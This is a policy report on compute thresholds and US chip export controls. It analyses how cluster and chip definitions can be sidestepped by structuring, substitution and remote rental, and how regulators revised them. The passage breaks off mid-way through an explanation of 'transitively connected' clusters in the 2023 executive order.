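# Scope definitions and substitution loopholes in compute-based AI controls

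## What a compute control measures and how its definition can be sidestepped

A compute control is a rule that limits, licenses or monitors the computing power, or compute, that people use for artificial intelligence. A current AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, a developer produces the model by adjusting its parameters step by step while passing text or other data through specialized processors called AI chips. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training and inference both use compute and need these chips, which are usually measured against Nvidia's H100.

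Modern compute controls began in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese organizations. Later laws and proposals apply to training runs, groups of linked chips and whole data centers. Each has to define exactly what it covers, so a developer can try to avoid it by, for example, splitting a large training run or data center into two smaller ones, or by reaching the same result with an input the definition doesn't count.

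### Why regulators count computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which much of the later literature builds on, gives four reasons for governing AI through compute. Large training runs need thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of electricity, which are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or dataset is easy to copy. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make the chips.

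A compute control is useful only if compute is linked to what a model can do, and for the most capable models that link is strong. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that estimated capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

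Across all 809 models in the same data, rather than just those at the top, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

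These results are compatible, but they support different kinds of threshold. A compute threshold can identify the few largest models of the day fairly well, but it becomes outdated as a marker of a fixed level of danger. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and whatever a developer can train below the threshold remains harmless. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the low rate, a capability that requires 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in two years. At the high rate, it would need about 3 × 10^21. This wide range makes it hard to choose a threshold.

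*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and data quantity. If that is right, developers with large clusters gained much more from the new algorithms than small ones did, so compute remained a better guide to capability than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest. The evidence is partly extrapolation, though, and the period ends before developers began using large amounts of compute for inference.

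Inference compute is the newer difficulty, because a developer can get more capability from the same training by having a model reason at greater length, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, attach no obligation to inference. In his example, a capability needs 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 when it samples repeatedly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as imperfect. One obstacle is that a developer knows the training total when training ends, while the inference total depends on what users do afterward.

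The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most appropriate one available for now, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Ansari similarly concludes that a threshold is useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look but insufficient as an entire regulatory regime.

### Five objects, two formulas

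A rule can apply to a chip, a cluster (chips linked to work on one job), a training run, a running system or a site, and the unit of measurement depends on which of these it covers. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second.

| What the rule covers | Usual unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | FLOP/s | One H100: about 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14 |
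| Cluster | FLOP/s, or H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100s: 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Training run | FLOP in total | 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Running system | FLOP/s during inference | The same model producing a million tokens per second: about 8 × 10^17 |
| Site | Megawatts | 20,000 H100s: more than 25 MW before cooling |

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations performed per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives examples of a limit on cluster capacity, 10^20 FLOP/s, and an initial ceiling on training, 10^25 FLOP. A cluster at that capacity limit, running at full speed, would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours.

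There are two common ways to estimate the total for a training run. The first starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and the roughly four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

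The other formula starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilization of 40%, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18, operations per second and need about 105 days to train the same model.

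Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) provide for both routes, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide for a model near the threshold, since the true figure behind a reported 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above 10^25.

The usable formula depends on who is measuring. The developer knows the parameters and tokens. A cloud company knows the chip type and hours, because it bills for them, but it generally can't see what the customer is doing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) estimates that a customer's total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run, since development involves repeated attempts. In the example above, the cloud company would record between 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP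 for a model whose final run took 3.6 × 10^25. The customer could therefore cross 10^26 only if the rule includes the repeated attempts.

The hardware formula also shows that a developer can get around any limit on speed by training for longer. If utilization stays the same, 5,000 chips running for 210 days perform as many operations as 10,000 chips running for 105 days, so the developer can train the same model with half the cluster.

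### When two halves count as one

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that one can view as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. This is fine as a working description, but as a legal definition it leaves unclear whether a developer with compute in two buildings has one cluster or two.

Suppose a law requires a license for any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. A parent company that wants 12,000 sets up two subsidiaries, and each installs 6,000 in its own building. The buildings are in neighboring towns and connected by a fiber line. Whether anyone needs a license depends on whether the law counts the two sites as one cluster.

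A threshold-only definition compares a quantity with a number, regardless of what the chips are connected to. If 12,000 chips are split evenly between two buildings, each building's 6,000 can fall below a threshold that the full 12,000 would exceed. This test is the cheapest to administer, but it lets the owner decide where one cluster stops and the next begins. It works better for training runs. If all 12,000 chips train one model, their operations count toward one total wherever the chips are, because "a training run" already means a single job.

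A physical connection test counts parts together when they share a site or a link. If the test is a shared site, the chips in the two towns count separately, unless the drafters allowed for some distance. If the test is a link, the chips count as one cluster of 12,000 when the fiber line carries more data per second than the law permits between separate clusters, and as two clusters of 6,000 otherwise. But the owner chooses the line and can pick a slow one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training methods often cut the communication between clusters by as much as a factor of 500, so a slow line is less of a handicap than it used to be.

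Under a functional connection test, parts count together if they do one job, regardless of the speed of the line between them. Two buildings need a license together if both train the same model, but not if one answers customers' questions and the other forecasts the weather. This test seems closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to check, because someone has to find out what the chips are doing, and that can change overnight.

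Common control means ownership or direction by one entity or its affiliates. Sister companies' chips therefore count together under the law, even if they are not networked. The evidence is in company registers and contracts. The test misses two unrelated firms that agree to train a model jointly. It also covers a conglomerate whose subsidiaries have never exchanged data.

American air-pollution regulators have struggled with the same choice since 1980. A large source of emissions needs a more demanding permit than a small one, so an owner may prefer two small plants to one large one. Under the rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), activities form one source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties and are under common control. Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, recounts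 that the agency considered a functional test in 1980 but rejected it, saying it would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses." Within a year, the EPA applied a similar test to two General Motors plants that stood a mile apart but shared a production line and were connected by a dedicated railway. It treated them as adjacent because of their "unique set up."

The practice lasted for decades. In a 2012 oil and gas case, a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers to distance alone. In 2019 Idsal, then the acting head of the agency's air office, returned to that reading for most industries. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a notice from the law firm Jackson Walker, describes the 2019 reading as still in effect and relevant to data centers with their own power plants.

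WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes one such dispute. In July 2026, three advocacy groups sent a notice of intent to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio. They allege that the developers split two gas-fired power plants and 151 backup diesel generators among several minor-source permits when a single major-source permit should have covered them all. No court has ruled on the claim.

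The air-pollution cases concern emissions, so they do not settle how chip controls would be interpreted. They do suggest that officials who have only a distance test will be tempted to consider function when distance alone gives an absurd result, and that a court may not let them. Drafters who want a functional test should therefore write it into the rule.

### Structuring, substitution and concealment

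The two-town arrangement is an example of structuring, which means dividing a regulated activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. The term comes from finance. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so some customers deposit $9,000 at a time. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself an offense.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how customers could evade a compute threshold by spreading a training run over several data centers or cloud companies. A company can spot this fairly easily among its own data centers, but when the run is split across companies, nobody can see the whole of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats an example from the research organization RAND, in which the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. *Governing Through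 the Cloud* estimates that a well-placed threshold would force an evader to use more than ten cloud companies, and that the number would rise as training runs grow.

Substitution leaves the regulated thing small and whole, and makes up the difference with an input that the rule does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to do this with a training threshold:

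- Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected data. The US executive order left unclear whether this compute counted. They propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
- Reuse of an existing model, for instance by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. The saving may be as much as tenfold.
- Expansion of a small trained model into a larger one, which saves between 20% and 76%.
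- Extra inference. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount on inference usually allows about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding the exchange goes further, with a saving of 1,000 to 10,000 times in return for 100,000 to a million times the inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these figures are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes. A regulator can add fine-tuning operations to training operations, since both go into making the model. Inference, the last item, is not part of making the model, so any rule that counted it would need a conversion rate between inference and training operations.

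Substitution occurs with hardware too. The US export rules of October 2022 exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* noted that more powerful gaming chips might eventually be used for the purposes the rules were meant to block. The developer with 5,000 chips also substitutes, by training for longer instead of faster.

Concealment is a separate matter. Barnett discusses hidden facilities and smuggled chips that appear in no supply-chain records. In these cases the definition may be sound, but the developer is secretly breaking the rule, and the remedy is inspection.

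Concealment, substitution and structuring differ in whether they would breach the rule if the regulator knew every fact. Concealment would, and substitution would not. Structuring depends on the definition, since sister companies comply under the threshold-only rule but not under common control. Tests of connection therefore address structuring, while addressing substitution requires counting the input that the definition leaves out. In practice people will combine methods. For example, a customer who spreads one run over ten cloud accounts under false names is both structuring and concealing.

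### Definitions that catch too much

Lowering the compute threshold or widening the test to close these loopholes also covers people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, which lawyers call over-inclusion.

Algorithmic progress creates pressure to set compute limits low. At the fastest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^21 in two years, which 16 H100s at 40% utilization could deliver in under a week. Sixteen H100s, the limit in one draft treaty, fill two standard servers, and a university department or a hospital that analyzes scans could own that many. Barnett accepts that monitoring smaller clusters makes tracking chips more difficult and more intrusive. Ansari's hardware paper quotes a stronger warning, that thresholds low enough to stop attacks by miniature AI systems would "significantly disrupt" many legitimate academic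 and business uses.

Wider tests can cover computing they were not meant to catch. A test based on common control would make a university add up the machines of laboratories that share only an employer. A test based on function has the same problem unless it specifies the function. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors in people's homes at its peak, all working on one job that was not AI training. Kryś and colleagues note that it was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s, but caution that the raw figure is a poor guide to how well such a pool could train a model. Electricity use is an even less precise test, because a power meter alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

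Drafters can narrow a definition further by adding a second condition. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered newly trained models only if they exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. That spares the university, but it also lets a developer avoid coverage by staying under either threshold. Exemptions by type of hardware create a similar loophole. A game studio can own many fast graphics processors without training anything, and the American exemption for gaming chips protects its suppliers' trade, but the exemption also covers buyers who want those chips for AI.

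## US chip export rules: from link speed to performance density

The US rules on exporting AI chips are the longest record of a company avoiding a compute definition by substituting a different product and a government then revising the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, which list measurable chip properties such as speed. Sending a chip with those properties to China requires a license, which BIS has usually refused. A chip that falls just outside the list can generally be sent without a license, so Nvidia has designed several chips to fall outside it.

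### 2022: fast chips with fast links

The original definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect that October. A chip fell under it only if it met both of two conditions:

- Speed: its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- Links: it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, adding both directions together and leaving out traffic to memory.

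Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to write each number. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so under a limit on operations per second alone, whether a chip exceeded the limit could depend on which number length its maker advertised. Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length corrects for this, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to 4,800. BIS also used the highest speed in the maker's brochure. It included chips that were "programmable to have" the faster link, so Nvidia could not simply sell the same chip with its link slowed in software.

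The link condition reflects how developers train large models. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. BIS in effect applied a physical connection test to a single component, by measuring how well the chip could be joined to others before anyone had built a cluster.

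Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, met both conditions. For China the company made the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had a link of 400 GB/s instead of 600. It likewise made the H800 from the newer H100 by cutting the link from 900 GB/s to 400. Both Chinese versions were below the link limit, so they needed no license, however fast they calculated. California's vetoed bill had the same weakness because it also applied only when two conditions were both met.

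The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to IFP, an American think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek used mostly H800s and a later Nvidia chip, the H20, to train V3 and R1, two models that surprised many American policymakers.

### 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the old definition with the one in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after receiving 43 public comments, including complaints that few people could understand the old one. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, explains the two main changes. BIS dropped the link condition, so a fast chip now needed a license regardless of its link speed. It also added a measure called performance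 density, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips.

The 2023 rule uses two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor. TPP is essentially the old speed measure renamed. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the criteria for calculating it are now clearer.

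The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its die covers 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A chip made for data centers falls under the 2023 definition if it fits any row of this table. The figures in the last two rows come from Export Compliance Daily.

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
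| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each with a TPP of 3,958 and a quarter of the silicon. On speed alone, all four would fall below 4,800, and a customer could buy four in place of one H100. But dividing a chip evenly doesn't change its density, so each quarter would still have a density of 19.4 and would fit the second row.

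The density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If Nvidia cut the design into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,583 and would need no license, however dense it was. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which adds wiring and delays. By raising the number of pieces needed from four to ten, BIS made structuring by chip size much less attractive but did not eliminate it.

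BIS still exempted some gaming chips, depending on whether the maker had designed or marketed them for data centers. This test depends partly on the maker's intentions, which are harder to measure than die area. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more could go to China under a license exception that requires the exporter to notify BIS. The exception also covers the less powerful data center chips.

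### The H20 and the missing memory limit

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just outside the limits in the 2023 table. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 in the third row. On a die the size of the H100's, that gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 in the fourth row. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could restore the full 900 GB/s.

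| Chip | Link speed | TPP | Density | 2022 definition | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,832 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed, but IFP estimates that it is 20% faster at inference. Inference is often limited by memory speed, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new token and is frequently idle until they arrive. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. This difference roughly matches IFP's estimate.

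Neither version of the definition limited memory speed. BIS had expressly left memory traffic out of the link condition in 2022, and TPP measures only arithmetic. Omitting memory speed was reasonable when controls were mainly about training, but it became a serious weakness once developers began to use large amounts of inference to generate training data, to run reinforcement learning (in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results) and to let finished models reason at length.

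In 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth more than $16 billion. IFP argued that the government could already block these orders under a separate provision of the 2022 rules, which forbids the use of even weaker chips in a Chinese "supercomputer." BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China* defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about 35 feet on each side. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s.

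This test of physical connection is based on volume, which gives buyers a reason to divide their hardware. IFP calculated that a site could hold up to about 2,700 H20s without becoming a supercomputer, so the three companies could have complied by spreading their order over almost 500 data centers. IFP thought this very unlikely, because AI data centers gain so much from scale. It also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule, since training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model within the limit would have taken at least four months. This evidence is weaker because Tencent never disclosed how long the training took.

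Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. But in July 2025, Nvidia said the government would grant licenses for the H20 after all.

By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) had restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only when it was sold separately. A Chinese chipmaker could no longer freely buy the memory to attach to its own processors, but a Chinese cloud company could still buy the same kind of memory already attached to an H20. The plan had also leaked nearly six months early, which gave Huawei time to prepare, and IFP reports that the company stockpiled a year's supply. BIS had described this danger in its 2023 rule, when it explained why it gave companies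 so little notice of new controls.

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control any data center chip that contains memory already restricted when exported separately, which would let it reuse an existing limit. Or it could limit the chip's memory bandwidth alongside TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust later. A 2026 proposal for regulating whole clusters also adds memory as a second limit.

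The next major change made exports easier. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. BIS now decides these applications case by case. The H200 has better memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and the definition still covers it.

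The conditions for approval concern supply and security as much as performance. Under the Federal Register text, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of these chips and won't lose factory capacity to production for China. The buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip. Sales to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

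### What each redesign cost

One could conclude from this history that chipmakers can always design around a hardware limit. BIS has to publish its limits, so engineers know exactly what they can build. Nvidia complied with the first limit by slowing the links between chips and with the second by slowing the arithmetic, and the H20 came within about 1% of that second limit. BIS can close each gap after it appears, but Chinese buyers keep the chips they bought in the meantime.

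The reply is that a chip that meets the limit is worse than the one it replaces. IFP, although very critical of how the government ran the controls, says that the H800 and the H20 are less powerful than the H100, and that Chinese companies would probably have developed strong models much faster with the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." It would be odd for him to name the bans if the H800 had been a full replacement, although a company that wants more chips has some reason to complain about shortages.

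How much a redesign reduces a chip's performance depends on the work. The H800 lost more than half of the H100's link speed but none of its 16-bit arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek evidently coped with the slower links. The H20 lost 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed, a heavy penalty for training, since a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in a job limited by calculation. For inference, the H20 was faster than the H100 if IFP's figure is right. The reply therefore works well for the uses that BIS had in mind when it chose its measures, but badly for inference, which became important afterward.

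Chinese buyers also had few good alternatives. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, would reach about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had parts for only around a million of them. As long as that was true, even a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened could be the best one available to a Chinese company. This made the H20 valuable and meant that a tighter limit would have had an effect.

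### Country caps counted in processing performance

A limit on each chip does not limit the number of chips. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to limit the total. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

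Countries fell into three groups. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) describes a draft from the previous month in which close allies such as Britain and Japan faced no strict limits, while China and Russia remained blocked. All other countries faced caps. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that the final version let each of these capped countries receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as much.

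An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 790 million TPP is about 49,900 H100s, or just under 100,000 with the doubling. Transformer estimated that the leading models of the time used clusters of around 20,000 H100s and that the next generation would use around 100,000. A capped country could have matched the existing leaders by putting most of its allowance into one cluster, but it would have needed the full doubled allowance to match the next generation.

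Adding up TPP removes the incentive to divide hardware. Ten chips, each with a tenth of the H100's performance, use as much of the allowance as one H100, whether they are in one building or several. The total can still miss substitutes, because the caps applied only to advanced chips as BIS defined them. H20s fell below every row of the 2023 table, so they would not have used any of the allowance.

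The draft also set limits based on common control. A company from an allied country that wanted general permission to build data centers in capped countries could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 10% in any single country outside it. An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Setting up subsidiaries would not avoid these limits, because they are calculated from all the computing power the company controls.

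No part of the rule was enforced. Chip companies and some allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not apply the rule. A draft replacement with tiered licensing circulated in February 2026 and was off the regulatory agenda by March, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). BIS formally repealed the caps in November 2026.

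### Renting chips abroad

These definitions all apply to shipped chips. A company in Beijing can instead rent time on a server in Bangkok, send its data and code over the internet, and receive a trained model without any chip entering China.

In a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity is not subject to the export rules (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer only results, not goods, software or technology.

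The 2023 amendments closed part of this gap with a test of common control. They required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This prevented a Chinese company from buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but did not clearly prevent it from renting them from an unrelated Singaporean owner.

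National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, as data centers there began to supply computing power to China. The trade figures alone can't show how many of the chips served Chinese customers remotely and how many were sent on to China illegally. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. No court or agency has ruled on the accusation.

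Congress responded first. On January 13, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, and the bill was still not law on November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

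Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had begun writing its own rule. The news site The Information reported in August 2026 that a draft could go to industry groups in September. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the resulting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19. It is in force as of December 2026, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19 and may revise it.

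Providing computing power to a customer involves no shipment of chips, so BIS regulates the chips according to their later use. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. If the owner of chips already in place starts serving such a customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, for which the owner needs a license. A data center that was already providing this much computing power has 90 days to get one.

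Exporters can't protect themselves by not asking who a data center's customers are. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. The rule also covers indirect rentals. If a firm from an unrestricted country rents chips and trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, the rental is treated as the Chinese company's own.

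WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. BIS also claims that "for an entity" has covered some rentals since 2023, those in which a restricted company is the only remote user of a data center or uses more than half of the center's computing power. It advises companies that violated this reading to report themselves. The stated aim of the 2023 amendment partly supports this reading, since Mondaq's 2023 summary mentions companies that set up "cloud or data servers in other countries" to keep training their models. But a data center owner who relied on the 2009 opinion had little reason to read the phrase that way.

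Other critics accept the aim of the restrictions but doubt that they would achieve it. As Gear Live reports, Charles Mok argued in *The Diplomat* that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries toward Chinese cloud companies, and the Government Accountability Office has found that physical exports alone strain BIS's resources. The Carnegie Endowment points out that American agencies can get some information about what Chinese firms are building when those firms rent American-linked computing power, and would lose it if the firms moved to Chinese hardware. These objections become stronger as Chinese chips improve.

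### When rented data centers count together

The November rule sets a limit of 12 million on "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that restricted companies can use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new control does not cover separately sold high-bandwidth memory. This limit is therefore also based on arithmetic performance and not on memory.

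The limit of 12 million TPP is the combined performance of about 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, these chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the European training threshold of 10^25. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for low-volume orders would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a license.

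An absolute number is much stricter for large data centers than a share. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies without those customers becoming its primary users. Under the November rule, the same operator needs a license at the 758th H100. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that, shortly before the November rule appeared, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia seems to have had a standard similar to the 2023 one in mind.

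An operator might try to stay below 12 million by dividing its Chinese customers' chips between two sites. BIS therefore adds up the computing power across "linked data centers," which it defines as separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole." The link may be physical or digital, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is close to a functional connection test. The description sets no minimum network speed, so an operator can't avoid having its sites counted together by choosing a slower line, as the owner of the two buildings in neighboring towns could under a bandwidth test.

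It is less clear how the limit applies when the customer splits the work. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. Together the 7,000 chips could train the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example in about 150 days, if slow connections between the sites didn't delay training. The operators don't pool their resources or balance each other's workloads, but the customer's software runs one job across all ten sites. BIS could argue that this makes them a unified whole. Each operator could answer that it has no link to the other nine and no way of knowing about them.

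The rule also makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that suggests products in an online store. Data centers may provide unlimited computing power for these systems if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The systems must do nothing else and can't generate new content. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exception depends on someone checking what a foreign customer runs on them.

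## The 2023 US executive order: a cluster defined by building and network speed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, limited its definition of a cluster to a single data center. Three years later, BIS began adding up the chips in linked data centers. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and computing power to the federal government, but it did not limit how much computing power anyone could own. The order placed a separate duty on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

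The order told the Commerce Department to define a large cluster and supplied a definition for use in the meantime. In the text published in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, the definition has three conditions:

- Place: the machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter."
- Network: they are "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
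- Speed: their theoretical maximum "for training AI" is 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

A cluster had to meet all three conditions, so an owner whose cluster failed any one of them did not have to report it. The 2022 chip definition had the same weakness, because a chip had to meet both of its conditions.

### What "transitively connected" means

The order defined neither "datacenter" nor "transitively connected." The second term comes from mathematics, where a relation is transitive if its holding between A and B, and between B and C, means that it also holds between A and C. Take four machines in a row:

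A — 400 Gbit/s — B — 400 Gbit/s — C — 50 Gbit/s — D

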